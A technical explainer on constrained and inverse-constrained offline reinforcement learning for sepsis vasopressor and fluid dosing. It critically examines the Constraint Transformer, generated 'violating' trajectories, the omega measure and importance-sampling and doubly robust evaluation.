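The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score, so a fall in the score from 2 to 1 raises the reward by 0.5, while a fall from 8 to 7 raises it by only 0.018. Because improving the sickest patients earns so little reward, their protection must depend largely on the limits.

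A further limit, which Yan and colleagues call the *guardian*, keeps the policy close to the records. It estimates how common each combination of patient state and treatment is in the data and classifies the rarest as outside the supported region. The policy's expected total of these rare combinations may not exceed a set limit. Conservative Q-learning discourages rare treatments, but a series of common treatments can still lead a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover. The guardian is meant to prevent that as well.

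The policy learns in a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from the most similar recorded cases. The comparison below shows what each part contributes. Agreement is the share of decisions that closely matched the clinician's, and the mortality estimates come from simulated patients.

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen and urine limits only | almost 0% | none reported |
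| Guardian only | 57.1% | 2.32% |
| Limits and guardian | 54.9% | 1.38% |
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% |

With only the oxygen and urine limits, the policy reduced the number of unsafe states in the simulator, but it changed vasopressor doses between windows about twelve times as much as clinicians did. The simulator probably made this possible. If a policy chooses a dose that no patient received, the simulator predicts the outcomes of the nearest recorded cases, which involve much lower doses. An absurd dose can then look as safe as an ordinary one, and the policy meets its limits only in the simulator.

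The guardian removed most of this problem, even without the clinical limits. In that version, Yan and colleagues applied the guardian as a large fixed penalty in the reward. A fixed penalty can evidently work if it is larger than anything the policy could gain. However, it then acts as a ban, and the designer has to know how large the penalty must be.

The mortality figures deserve little weight because the policy was trained and evaluated on the same kind of simulator, so any simulator error it learned to exploit also improves its score. Yan and colleagues also prove that a policy meeting the guardian's limit will stay within the supported region with high probability. The proof uses a polynomial boundary, but the experiments replace it with a density estimate because the polynomial is too slow to compute on a large dataset.

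A more practical weakness is that the 13 features Yan and colleagues kept do not include blood pressure or lactate. They selected the time-varying features by their correlation with SOFA. Because blood pressure is missing from the state, the policy cannot use it to set the vasopressor dose, and nobody could add a limit on low pressure without first changing the state.

Limits on the patient's condition can also penalise something that treatment cannot change. A patient with established kidney failure may make almost no urine whatever the policy does. The cost then builds up in every window, and if the simulator predicts even slightly more urine after extra fluid, training can favour overloading the patient.

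The guardian has a different weakness, because it measures only how common a treatment is. A combination may be rare because it is dangerous or because few patients needed it, and the guardian excludes it in either case. A common mistake by clinicians counts as well supported, and only the limits on oxygen and urine could catch it.

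## Learning a cost function from patient histories

A hand-written cost function covers only the dangers its designers thought of. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* instead infers the cost function from expert behaviour. If experts passed up available reward, the states and actions they avoided were probably forbidden.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that looks for the shortest path across a grid. The expert's recorded path makes a detour. The program first goes straight to the goal, then marks the squares on that route as forbidden because the expert never entered them. It then takes the shortest remaining path, compares it with the expert's, and repeats the process until the two match.

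In sepsis, the shortcut might be a very high vasopressor dose that a program predicts will lower the SOFA score quickly. If doctors kept giving moderate doses to similar patients, the method would infer that the high dose should not be given to those patients.

Inferring the constraint requires a known reward. Doctors may avoid a dose because it is dangerous or because it achieves little, and the records alone don't show which. Liu and colleagues explain that these methods therefore usually take the reward as given and infer only the constraint.

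A program could also use the same records to learn a penalty to subtract from the reward. But the reward can outweigh a learned penalty, just as it can a hand-written one. Liu and colleagues point out that a learned penalty may stop working when the reward changes, whereas a learned constraint would still hold.

### The likelihood of the experts' choices

The usual mathematical form is the *maximum-entropy* model. It assumes that experts never break a constraint and that, among the allowed trajectories, they choose those with more reward more often. Let R(τ) be the total reward of a trajectory τ. Let 𝟙_C(τ) equal 1 if the trajectory respects the constraints C, and 0 if it breaks one. The probability of observing N recorded trajectories is then:

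$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau_i)}{Z_C},\qquad Z_C=\sum_{\tau}e^{R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$$

Z_C adds up the same quantity over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities total 1. Each extra point of reward makes an allowed trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. In this model, experts can therefore make mistakes, but they rarely make ones that lose a lot of reward. Some versions multiply the reward by a number β. Experts nearly always find the best allowed trajectory when β is large, and choose almost at random when it is near zero.

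Suppose there are three possible courses of treatment, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and every recorded patient received the one with a reward of 1. The table shows how well different constraints explain this choice.

| Forbidden courses | Probability of the course that doctors chose |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The course worth 2 | 73% |
| The course worth 0 | 27% |
| Both | 100% |

Forbidding the most rewarding course of treatment explains most of the doctors' behaviour. Also forbidding the least rewarding course adds little, because doctors would seldom have chosen it anyway, but it still raises the likelihood of the recorded treatments. In general, that likelihood is highest when the constraint forbids everything missing from the records, which would leave a policy able only to copy what the doctors did.

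Researchers prevent this by adding a penalty for each thing the constraint forbids. In the example, subtracting 0.5 per forbidden course from the logarithm of each patient's probability leaves only the course worth 2 forbidden. The penalty favours constraints that forbid less, but doesn't guarantee the right one. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because several different constraints can explain the same behaviour equally well.

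### The feasibility function and its gradient

Nobody can list every forbidden combination when the state consists of 48 continuous readings. Malik and colleagues therefore replaced the list in 2021 with a neural network called the *feasibility function*, ζ_θ(s, a), where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. It estimates the probability that action *a* is allowed in state *s*. The feasibility of a whole trajectory is the product over its steps, and the cost of a step is 1 minus its feasibility:

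$$\zeta_\theta(\tau)=\prod_{t}\zeta_\theta(s_t,a_t),\qquad c_\theta(s,a)=1-\zeta_\theta(s,a)$$

If three steps have feasibilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their costs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The product of the feasibilities is 0.072, so one very doubtful step is enough to make the whole trajectory doubtful.

Training changes θ to make the experts' records more likely. The direction of each change is the gradient of the log-likelihood, here averaged over trajectories:

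$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_e}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\tau\sim\pi_\zeta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\hat\tau)\big]$$

Here π_e is the experts' policy, and π_ζ is the policy that pursues reward under the current constraint. The expert average raises the feasibility of what experts did, while the policy average, which comes from differentiating Z_C, lowers the feasibility of what the policy does. These changes cancel where the two policies behave alike, leaving a lower feasibility for treatments that the policy chooses and experts do not.

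*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the constraint as a classifier that separates the states the learned policy visits from those the expert visits as sharply as possible. The cost can therefore include any difference that helps tell the two groups apart, whether or not it is dangerous.

The policy average is also the obstacle to using the method in hospitals. Each time the constraint changes, the policy has to change too, and computing the average requires new trajectories from the updated policy. Researchers can generate these in minutes with a robot simulator, but not from a fixed set of hospital records.

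### From readings and doses to step costs

Fang and colleagues' Constraint Transformer makes the cost depend on the patient's history and replaces the policy's trajectories with generated ones. A transformer is a neural network for sequences, best known as the basis of language models.

For sepsis, the network receives up to ten 4-hour windows. It converts the 48 readings in each window (the state) into a list of 64 numbers, called an *embedding*, and the two doses (the action) into another, so ten windows produce 20 embeddings. Both embeddings from a window share a learned code for its position in the sequence.

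The embeddings then pass through three layers of *causal attention*. For each embedding, an attention layer calculates how relevant the others are and mixes in information from them in those proportions. "Causal" means that each output uses no information from later in the stay, so the output for the third window, d₃, can use only the first three windows. A linear function then converts each output d_t into one number, the step cost c_t.

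The Constraint Transformer can therefore assign different costs to the same treatment for the man and woman from the first section, who had the same current readings but different histories. It can also penalise a jump in dose from 0.15 to 0.95 µg/kg/min, because the history includes the previous dose, but only if it learns to do so from the training data.

### Weighting the steps

A further attention layer decides how much each step counts towards the cost of the whole trajectory. Fang and colleagues adapted it from a method for learning human preferences. Besides the step cost, each output d_t yields two lists of numbers, a *query* q_t and a *key* k_t. The program compares each step's query with the keys of all the steps, and a function called softmax converts the results into shares that add up to 1. The weight of a step is its average share:

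$$w_t=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\operatorname{softmax}\big(\langle q_i,k_1\rangle,\dots,\langle q_i,k_T\rangle\big)_t,\qquad C(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,c_t$$

The table works through an invented trajectory of three steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares from step 1's query | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Shares from step 2's query | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shares from step 3's query | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
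| Weight (average share) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Step cost | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weight × step cost | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

The trajectory's cost is 0.60, compared with 0.40 for a plain mean of the step costs. The dangerous third step accounts for nine-tenths of the total. Fang and colleagues added the layer because a plain average could obscure one bad decision among nine ordinary ones.

The formula does not guarantee that the dangerous steps get the large weights. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the same step costs would give 0.28, less than the plain mean. The network has to learn useful weights from the training data.

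The weights always add up to 1, so C is an average rather than a total. A patient who spends one window at a step cost of 0.9 and a patient who spends ten windows there both score 0.9 if their records contain nothing else, although a clinician would usually worry more about the second patient.

### Using the cost at the bedside

Each step cost depends only on the past, but the weights depend on the whole sequence, including later steps. This makes little difference when researchers score a completed stay, but it matters during a stay because the later steps have not happened yet.

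After two steps of the invented trajectory, there are no comparisons with step 3 yet. The remaining shares, rescaled to add up to 1, are all 0.5, so the two steps have weights of 0.5 each and the cost so far is 0.15. Four hours later, the cost is 0.60 and the weight of step 1 has fallen to 0.2, although nothing about that step has changed.

A doctor reviewing a case might also reasonably give an early decision less weight once a later crisis has overshadowed it. But choosing the next dose requires a number that does not depend on the future. The step cost and the weighted cost of the windows recorded so far both meet this condition. A fair test of a bedside warning would cut each record off at every window and calculate the cost only from the data before the cut. Scores calculated on completed stays could make the warning look more timely than it would have been.

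The same problem affects the policy. The constrained objective in the previous section adds up a cost for each step, whereas C is a single score for the whole trajectory. Fang and colleagues use C to train the policy but don't specify how they convert it into step costs. If the trained policy has to track its remaining cost allowance, it will need a cost for the current window before that window's final weight is available.

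### Generating examples of unsafe care

Hospital records contain no trajectories labelled unsafe, so Fang and colleagues generate unsafe trajectories, which they call *violating data*. They train two linked models on the records. The policy model learns to predict the doctor's next doses, with a bonus for varied choices. The *world model* learns to predict the reward and the patient's next readings.

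Both models also receive the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards still to come. The program can calculate this sum exactly from a completed record, so the models learn which doses tended to precede high or low returns. When the models later generate a trajectory, the researchers can set the return-to-go to ask for a better or worse result.

To generate violating data, the model starts with a real patient's initial readings and an unrealistically high target return, then predicts a dose, a reward and the next readings. It subtracts the predicted reward from the target and repeats the process until it has ten steps, which cover 40 hours. Because the target is higher than the return the doctors achieved, the model is expected to take risks that they refused.

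Fang and colleagues tried target returns of 1, 5, 10, 40 and 50. With their SOFA-only reward as printed, the highest possible return over ten windows is about 6.8, for a patient whose score falls from 24 to 0 in the first window and stays there. For a patient who starts at 8, the maximum is about 3.6. Unless the code rescales the rewards, no treatment could reach a target of 10, and a target of 50 is far outside the training data, so the doses the models produce for such targets are extrapolations.

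A target of 1, by contrast, is ordinary, since a patient who stays at a SOFA score of 5 for ten windows has a return of 1.9. Yet the choice of target hardly affected the final policies. Their scores on the combined dose measure ranged from 54.25% to 55.80%, with reported errors of nearly 2 points. The high target may therefore not be what makes the generated data useful for training.

### What the generated trajectories contain

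Fang and colleagues checked whether the generated readings were physically possible. More than 99% of values fell within the legal range for most variables, but only 60–70% did for gender and readmission. The researchers attribute the lower figures to the weak relationship between these two variables and the others.

Neither variable has much to do with unsafe treatment, but both could distort the cost. Training contrasts real records with generated ones, so an impossible gender code identifies a record as generated. The network could learn to assign a high cost to such codes without learning anything about vasopressors. Copying fixed characteristics from the real patient into every generated window would remove this clue, but subtler ones might remain, such as readings that change more smoothly than they do in real patients.

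Fang and colleagues found that most of the generated doses in the "violating data" were within the legal range and that the model only occasionally chose one that was inappropriate for the patient's state. A trajectory labelled as violating may therefore contain many reasonable decisions.

Researchers could test what the network has learned by using the same models to generate control trajectories with ordinary target returns. If the cost function also rated these as dangerous, it would be detecting artificial records rather than unsafe care.

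### The training loop

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the policy model and the world model together on the records until they stop improving.
2. Draw starting states from the records and generate violating trajectories with the high target return.
3. Draw a batch of recorded trajectories and an equal batch of violating ones, and adjust the Constraint Transformer so that the violating trajectories cost more and the recorded ones less.
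4. Train the treatment policy to maximise the reward while keeping the learned cost under its limit.
5. Return to step 2.

With φ for the Constraint Transformer's weights, D_v for the violating data and D_e for the expert data, the adjustment in step 3 follows this gradient:

$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau_v\sim\mathcal{D}_v}\big[\nabla_\phi\log C_\phi(\tau_v)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau_e\sim\mathcal{D}_e}\big[\nabla_\phi\log C_\phi(\tau_e)\big]$$

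It resembles the maximum-entropy gradient with the signs reversed, because it uses cost instead of feasibility. But feasibility is 1 minus cost, so an exact translation would contain log(1 − C) rather than log C. The difference affects which trajectories influence training most. A recorded trajectory with a cost of 0.01 influences the learned cost 50 times as strongly as one with a cost of 0.5 under log C, but only about half as strongly under log(1 − C).

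With the printed formula, the training objective also improves without limit as the cost of recorded trajectories approaches zero, and it is undefined for negative costs, which the linear calculation of c_t allows. The code presumably prevents both problems. The maximum-entropy model therefore motivates this training rule but does not justify it mathematically, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous theoretical analysis of their method.

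A bigger departure from the original method is that the treatment policy from step 4 never contributes to the violating data. In the grid example, the program's latest path showed which squares to forbid next, but here the generator stays fixed after step 1. If the treatment policy learns a dangerous treatment that the generator never produced, no later round will correct the cost. Letting the latest policy choose the doses in step 2, with the world model predicting the results, would restore the feedback, but the predictions would become less reliable as the policy's doses differed more from those in the records.

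The cost limit of 10 from the previous section, which two of the algorithms used, may not restrict the policy in step 4 either. If the learned step costs lie between 0 and 1, their total over ten windows cannot exceed 10. The paper does not report the scale of the learned costs, so it is unclear whether the limit has any effect.

### Treating recorded care as expert care

The expert data come from 14,313 patients, and Fang and colleagues describe no step that removes patients who died. If 13% died, as in Raghu and colleagues' cohort, about 1,900 of the expert trajectories end in death. Fang and colleagues list this as a limitation because the method assumes that clinicians respected every constraint and earned as much reward as possible.

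Some patients could not have been saved, so a death does not show that the treatment was bad. But the records also contain real mistakes, and training lowers the cost of everything in the records, including those mistakes. A treatment's learned cost depends roughly on how much more common it is in the generated data than in the records. If the generator has copied a harmful habit from the doctors, the habit appears about equally often in both, so the increase and decrease in its cost cancel and the cost function does not penalise it. Ren and Liao suspect that such records also contain hidden cases of vasopressors being withdrawn during comfort care. Training would similarly treat these withdrawals as expert treatment for a very sick patient.

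Keeping only the survivors in the expert data would cause a different error. Survivors were healthier on average and needed less treatment, so high doses would become rare. The cost function might then penalise those doses even for patients who needed them. Clinicians could filter the data better by judging whether the care was reasonable, whatever the outcome, but reviewing 14,313 stays would take a great deal of their time.

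Liu and colleagues describe methods that do not require perfect experts. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) use groups of demonstrations that people have ranked and look for constraints that explain the ranking. With this method, clinicians could rank a few hundred short trajectories instead of approving every record. Subramanian and colleagues (2024) developed a method that takes a chosen confidence level and returns a constraint that is, with that level of confidence, at least as strict as the true one. Researchers can also use it to tell when they have gathered enough demonstrations, which would be useful for rare patient states.

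The assumption that doctors were maximising the chosen reward is just as doubtful. Doctors start a vasopressor for a patient in shock even though this lowers the SOFA-only reward. A program that uses this reward would find no benefit to explain the loss, and could correctly infer that leaving the low blood pressure untreated was forbidden, even though the reward itself was wrong. Fang and colleagues rely on this kind of correction when they argue that a learned cost can make up for what a simple reward omits.

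But doctors also choose treatments with lower reward for reasons unrelated to danger. A patient may refuse a treatment, or the unit may be short of staff or equipment. The inference method cannot distinguish these reasons from danger, so it can assign a high cost to a treatment that was merely unavailable.

### Treating a high return as a sign of danger

Violating data depend on the converse assumption, that a trajectory which earns a higher return than the doctors did must have broken a constraint. This holds if doctors got the highest return that the constraints allowed, but not if they sometimes missed a better treatment that was also safe. A faster recovery than they achieved would then count as an example of unsafe care, although finding such recoveries is the main reason for training a policy.

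The effect is probably limited where the records contain similar successes. Some real patients recover quickly, and training lowers the cost of their trajectories. The risk is greatest for improvements that no doctor in the records tried, because only the generated data would contain them.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, handle this conflict differently. Their method, SafeQIL, rates each state-action pair by combining the expected reward with an assessment of the state's safety. A high-reward trajectory with some potentially unsafe steps can therefore still count as promising, instead of being rejected because its reward is high. In medicine, judging steps separately makes more sense than condemning 40 hours of treatment as a whole. However, they compared SafeQIL with other methods on benchmark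 tasks, not on patient records.

### Finding the forbidden step without generating patients

Quan, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, also learn constraints from a fixed dataset, but they do not generate new trajectories. Their method, ICSDICE, works with *distributions*, meaning how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. A distribution is *superior* if some policy could produce it and it earns more reward than the experts did:

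$$\mathcal{O}=\big\{\rho^{\pi}:\ \mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi}}[r(s,a)]>\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r(s,a)]\big\}$$

Here ρ^π is the distribution of policy π, and ρ_E is the experts' distribution. If the experts did as well as the constraints allowed, every superior distribution must include at least one forbidden combination. ICSDICE estimates superior distributions by reweighting the recorded steps, with a penalty for moving too far from the data. For each superior distribution, it then assigns a cost to at least one combination that the experts never used.

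Suppose a superior distribution combines a common fluid dose, a common vasopressor dose and an extreme vasopressor dose. If experts used the first two, the cost must be assigned to the extreme dose. The Constraint Transformer would label the whole trajectory as violating and rely on the expert data to cancel the cost of the two common doses. ICSDICE assigns cost more precisely, but its cost function depends only on the current state and action, so it accounts for the patient's history only if the state includes it.

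ICSDICE also needs both expert trajectories and records from policies that may have broken the constraint (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*). Robotics researchers can produce the second kind in a simulator, but a hospital has only one body of records, and someone would have to decide which stays were not expert. Choosing the stays that ended in death would again confuse a bad outcome with bad care.

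According to Liu and colleagues, ICSDICE learns only hard constraints, which allow no violations, and its performance is unstable, depending heavily on its settings, how it measures distance from the data, and the mix of expert, unsafe and mediocre trajectories. Guiliang Liu co-wrote the survey, the ICSDICE paper and the Constraint Transformer paper, so these criticisms come partly from one of ICSDICE's own authors, and the survey's description of the approach as promising for healthcare is not an independent endorsement.

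Zhang and colleagues return to generated examples but keep them close to the demonstrations. Their method, designed for robots, learns from expert trajectories how the robot moves, then searches near those trajectories for changes that would have increased the reward. It treats the higher-reward versions as infeasible. In sepsis, this would mean raising a recorded dose from 0.15 to 0.18 µg/kg/min, rather than demanding a return that no patient could reach. The model's predictions should be more trustworthy for such small changes, because it has data from similar situations.

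Optimisation theory gives a further condition for inferring constraints from an expert's decisions. If a small change to a decision would have increased the reward and the expert did not make it, the expert was probably at the limit set by a constraint. If no small change would have increased the reward, the constraint played no part in that decision.

This inference is sound for Zhang and colleagues because their demonstrations are solutions to an optimisation problem, which makes them optimal by design. Doctors, however, round their doses, follow local habits and adjust infusions when they have time. Many of their choices could be slightly better without being close to dangerous, so applying the condition to hospital records would produce false constraints.

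*medR*, a clinical paper from 2026, avoids these problems by correcting the reward instead. A learned cost, by contrast, needs some check that it has found the right constraint. The standard tests use simulations with known limits. Liu and colleagues describe simulated robots that must not move beyond a certain position and simulated cars that must stay at least 20 metres apart. The researchers set these limits and hid them from the program, so they can measure how accurately it recovers them. This check isn't possible for patients with sepsis, because nobody has a list of the true limits to compare against.

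## Testing whether a learned cost makes treatment safer

A learned cost should rise when treatment becomes dangerous, and a policy that keeps it low should treat patients better than one that ignores it. Fang and colleagues tested both claims for the Constraint Transformer in the October 2024 preprint that introduced it. They used only past records, and no patient received the policy's doses, so every test measures safety indirectly.

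### Severe illness or dangerous treatment

Fang and colleagues first compared the learned cost with signs of severe illness. The cost rose with mortality, SOFA score, lactate and abnormal blood pressure. It also rose with NEWS2, an early warning score that hospitals calculate from vital signs such as breathing rate, pulse and temperature. When they removed the second attention layer, which weights the steps of a stay, the cost followed these measures less closely.

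They describe mean blood pressure and NEWS2 as hidden variables. The reward leaves these out, but the model receives mean blood pressure and most of the NEWS2 components as inputs. A network given a patient's blood pressure can easily produce a number that varies with it, so the result doesn't show that the model inferred a danger that was missing from its inputs.

A bigger problem is that a cost could pass all these comparisons by measuring only how sick patients are, because sicker patients die more often under any care. The invented values below compare such a cost with one that changes with the dose.

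| Patient and treatment | Cost that measures only illness | Cost that responds to treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, no vasopressor | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Stable, extreme dose | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| In shock, no vasopressor | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| In shock, moderate dose | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The illness-only cost would rise with mortality, SOFA and lactate, but it does not directly favour one dose over another. It could still influence treatment indirectly if the program correctly predicted which doses would keep the patient out of shock, but this is as hard to learn from the records as the effect of a dose on survival.

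The cost that responds to treatment might correlate only weakly with mortality. If doctors gave every patient in shock a moderate dose, this cost would be low for nearly everyone in the records, including those who died. The method also assumes that the recorded doctors respected every constraint. If they did, a high cost for patients who died is a false alarm, even though it looks like a success in this test.

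A more direct test would keep the patient's history fixed and change only the dose. Researchers could group patients by blood pressure, lactate and SOFA score, then calculate the learned cost for each group at vasopressor doses of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 µg/kg/min. For a stable patient, the cost should rise with the dose. For a patient in shock, it should be high at zero, fall as the dose increases, and rise again at extreme doses. An ordinary model that predicts death from the patient's readings would be a useful comparison, because it should pass the original tests but fail this one.

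### The omega measure

To test the policy itself, Fang and colleagues used a measure called omega (ω). It starts with the gap between the dose a policy recommends and the dose the doctor gave. It then compares patients who survived with patients who died, and estimates how often the gap was larger for the patient who died:

$$\omega=\Pr\big(d_{\text{died}}>d_{\text{survived}}\big)$$

Here *d* is the gap. The reasoning is that if a policy's recommendations are good, patients whose doctors happened to treat them in a similar way to those recommendations should have survived more often. If the gaps are unrelated to survival, omega is 50%. The printed definition uses a signed difference, so an overdose and an underdose of the same size would count in opposite directions. The measure makes sense only if the code uses the absolute difference.

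| Learning algorithm | Cost function | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | none | 51.15% |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | none | 58.90% |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | learned | 60.00% |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | learned | 54.49% |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | written by GPT-4 | 57.88% |

The best policy, which uses the learned cost, scores 8.85 points more than DDPG. Changing the algorithm accounts for 7.75 of those points, and adding the learned cost accounts for the other 1.10. The reported spread of the best score is 1.49, so the 1.10-point gain could easily be due to chance.

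BCQ-Lagrangian keeps doses close to recorded ones and enforces its cost limit with an adjustable penalty. With this algorithm, the policy trained on the cost written by GPT-4 scores 3.39 points higher than the policy trained on the learned cost. The cost limit of 10 may hardly have restricted either policy, so this comparison is weak evidence against the learned cost. It still counts against any claim that a learned cost is reliably better than a written one.

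### Why low doses score well

Omega is also biased towards undertreatment. Suppose a doctor gave 0.1 µg/kg/min to a patient who survived and 0.5 to a sicker patient who died. A policy that never gives vasopressors has gaps of 0.1 and 0.5, so the pair counts in its favour. The same pair counts against a policy that recommends 0.5 for both patients, because its gaps are 0.4 and 0. This happens because doctors give more of the drug to sicker patients, and it would happen whether or not the drug helped.

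Gottesman and colleagues had described this fault in 2018. Several earlier studies had plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses and found a U shape, with mortality lowest where the gap was zero. This seemed to show that patients did best when doctors agreed with the policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plots for a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone. Both produced the same U shape, and for vasopressors the curves for all three policies were indistinguishable.

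Part of the cause was how the studies grouped doses. Most recorded doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every group except the highest is close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless a policy recommended doses in the highest group, its curve looked almost the same as the curve for giving nothing.

The results of Fang and colleagues also show that a high omega score cannot establish that a policy would keep patients alive. The policy trained with their hand-written cost gave almost no vasopressor, yet it scored 59.85% on the vasopressor version of omega, nearly ten points above chance.

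Comparing only patients who were equally ill before the dose would reduce this bias. Reporting the score of a policy that never treats alongside each policy's score would also let readers see how much of the result came from low doses alone.

### Safe doses that may be too low

In the dose audit, the policy with the learned cost never recommended more than 0.75 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, a dose that DDPG exceeded in 7.44% of cases. The learned cost is probably part of the reason, because the same algorithm recommended dangerously high doses without a cost function. The policy with the learned cost also did better than the one with the hand-written cost, whose highest dose was a hundred times smaller.

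But the highest dose the policy recommended was 0.11, near the bottom of the typical range of 0.1 to 0.2. Its doses therefore stayed below 0.75 and never changed by more than 0.11 between windows, so it would pass every check in the audit even if it had learned nothing about individual patients.

The man with pneumonia from the first section needed 0.15 in his second window, and the policy would have given him at least a quarter less. For a patient on 0.5 whose mean arterial pressure is only 66 mmHg, the policy would cut the dose by at least 78%. That drop of at least 0.39 could be fatal, but it is well within the audit's limit of 0.75 on dose changes.

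Some patients on high doses might have done as well on lower ones, but a policy's recommending less is not evidence that they would have. Researchers should at least list the policy's doses for every window in which doctors gave more than 0.2, along with the patient's blood pressure at the time. They should also count how often the policy gives less than half the doctor's dose to a patient whose pressure remains below 65 mmHg after fluid. Wu and colleagues' underdosing rule would miss many of these cases because it applies only when the policy gives no vasopressor.

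Another result casts doubt on the maximum dose of 0.11. Fang and colleagues report the root-mean-square error between each policy's vasopressor doses and the doctors' doses, a type of average that gives large errors extra weight. A policy that never gives the drug has an error of 0.32. If the policy with the learned cost never gives more than 0.11, its error can be at most 0.43 (0.32 + 0.11), but the reported error is 1.13. The two results cannot both describe the same policy on the same patients in the same units. A difference in units may explain the discrepancy, but readers cannot rely on either number until it is explained.

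### Reweighting past patients

Omega does not estimate how many patients would live under a new policy. *Off-policy evaluation* attempts this with outcomes recorded under the doctors' policy. One common method, weighted importance sampling, gives each recorded patient a weight ρ that reflects how likely the new policy would have been to give the same treatments:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i \rho_i G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

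G is the patient's return, π is the new policy and π_b is the doctors' policy. The table gives an example with three invented patients, each with two windows.

| Patient | First window: new policy ÷ doctors | Second window: new policy ÷ doctors | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 | 2 | +15 |
| B | 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 | −15 |
| C | 0 ÷ 0.2 = 0 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 | 0 | +15 |

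The estimate is (30 − 7.5) ÷ 2.5 = 9, whereas the average return in the records is 5. Patient C doesn't count toward the estimate because the new policy would never have given C's first treatment.

With longer stays, a few patients dominate the estimate. Over eighteen treatments, a patient's weight is about 27 if the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the doctors to choose each one, and about 0.02 if it is 0.8 times as likely. The first patient counts nearly 1,500 times as much as the second, although the policies differ only modestly in each window.

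Gottesman and colleagues found that, for a learned policy that always chose one treatment in each state, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 windows, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 patients had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 6 windows. The estimates therefore came mainly from short, untypical stays.

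This selection can favour an absurd policy. In one comparison, a weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating patients above the learned policy, the doctors' decisions and random treatment. Only patients who had received neither fluid nor vasopressors remained in that calculation, and their risk of death was low from the start.

Weighted importance sampling ranked the Constraint Transformer's policy first in sepsis. Since that policy recommends little vasopressor, the method probably gives most weight to patients who needed little, which would produce a good score even if the policy harmed everyone else. The ventilation results give another reason to doubt the method's scores, because Fang and colleagues report 0.86 for their policy and 1.01 for one that always chooses the maximum settings, which no doctor would use for every patient.

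### Correcting a model's forecast

The *doubly robust* estimator ranked the same sepsis policy last, at −3.08. This method combines the weights with a model that predicts returns. It works backwards from the end of each stay:

$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_t=\hat v(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma\,\hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1}-\hat q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The first term, v̂, is the model's forecast if the new policy treats the patient, and q̂ is its forecast after the dose the doctor gave. The part in brackets is the error in q̂, and ρ_t weights it by how much more or less likely the new policy was than the doctor to choose that dose in that window. In theory, the estimate is correct on average if either the model or the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices are correct, which explains the name.

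In practice, both may be wrong, and large weights amplify the errors. Suppose the model forecasts +8 under the new policy and +4 after the recorded dose, and the patient survives the final window with a reward of +15. The second forecast is 11 too low, so with a weight of 2 the estimate becomes 8 + 2 × 11 = 30, twice the highest possible return. Averaging over many patients should cancel such overestimates, but not when a few weights are enormous. Gottesman and colleagues found that the ordinary doubly robust method could give estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range, which in their study was −100 to +100.

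A weighted version gives more believable numbers but still depends on the model. In the same study, the model alone gave the learned policy an estimated value of about 70. With the study's discounting, a policy under which nobody died would score only about 50 for stays of average length, so the model was predicting both perfect survival and much shorter stays.

The two estimators can disagree because weighted importance sampling gives most weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy recommends, while the doubly robust method also depends on forecasts for the other patients. A low doubly robust score does not prove that the Constraint Transformer's policy is dangerous. But when one method ranks a policy first and the other ranks it last, choosing the favourable result is not justified.

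### When several estimates agree

Agreement between estimators is better than disagreement, but it can still mislead. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) evaluated one policy with three methods, including the weighted methods and fitted Q-evaluation. Fitted Q-evaluation learns action values for a fixed policy by replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with the value of the action the policy would take.

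| Method | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 |

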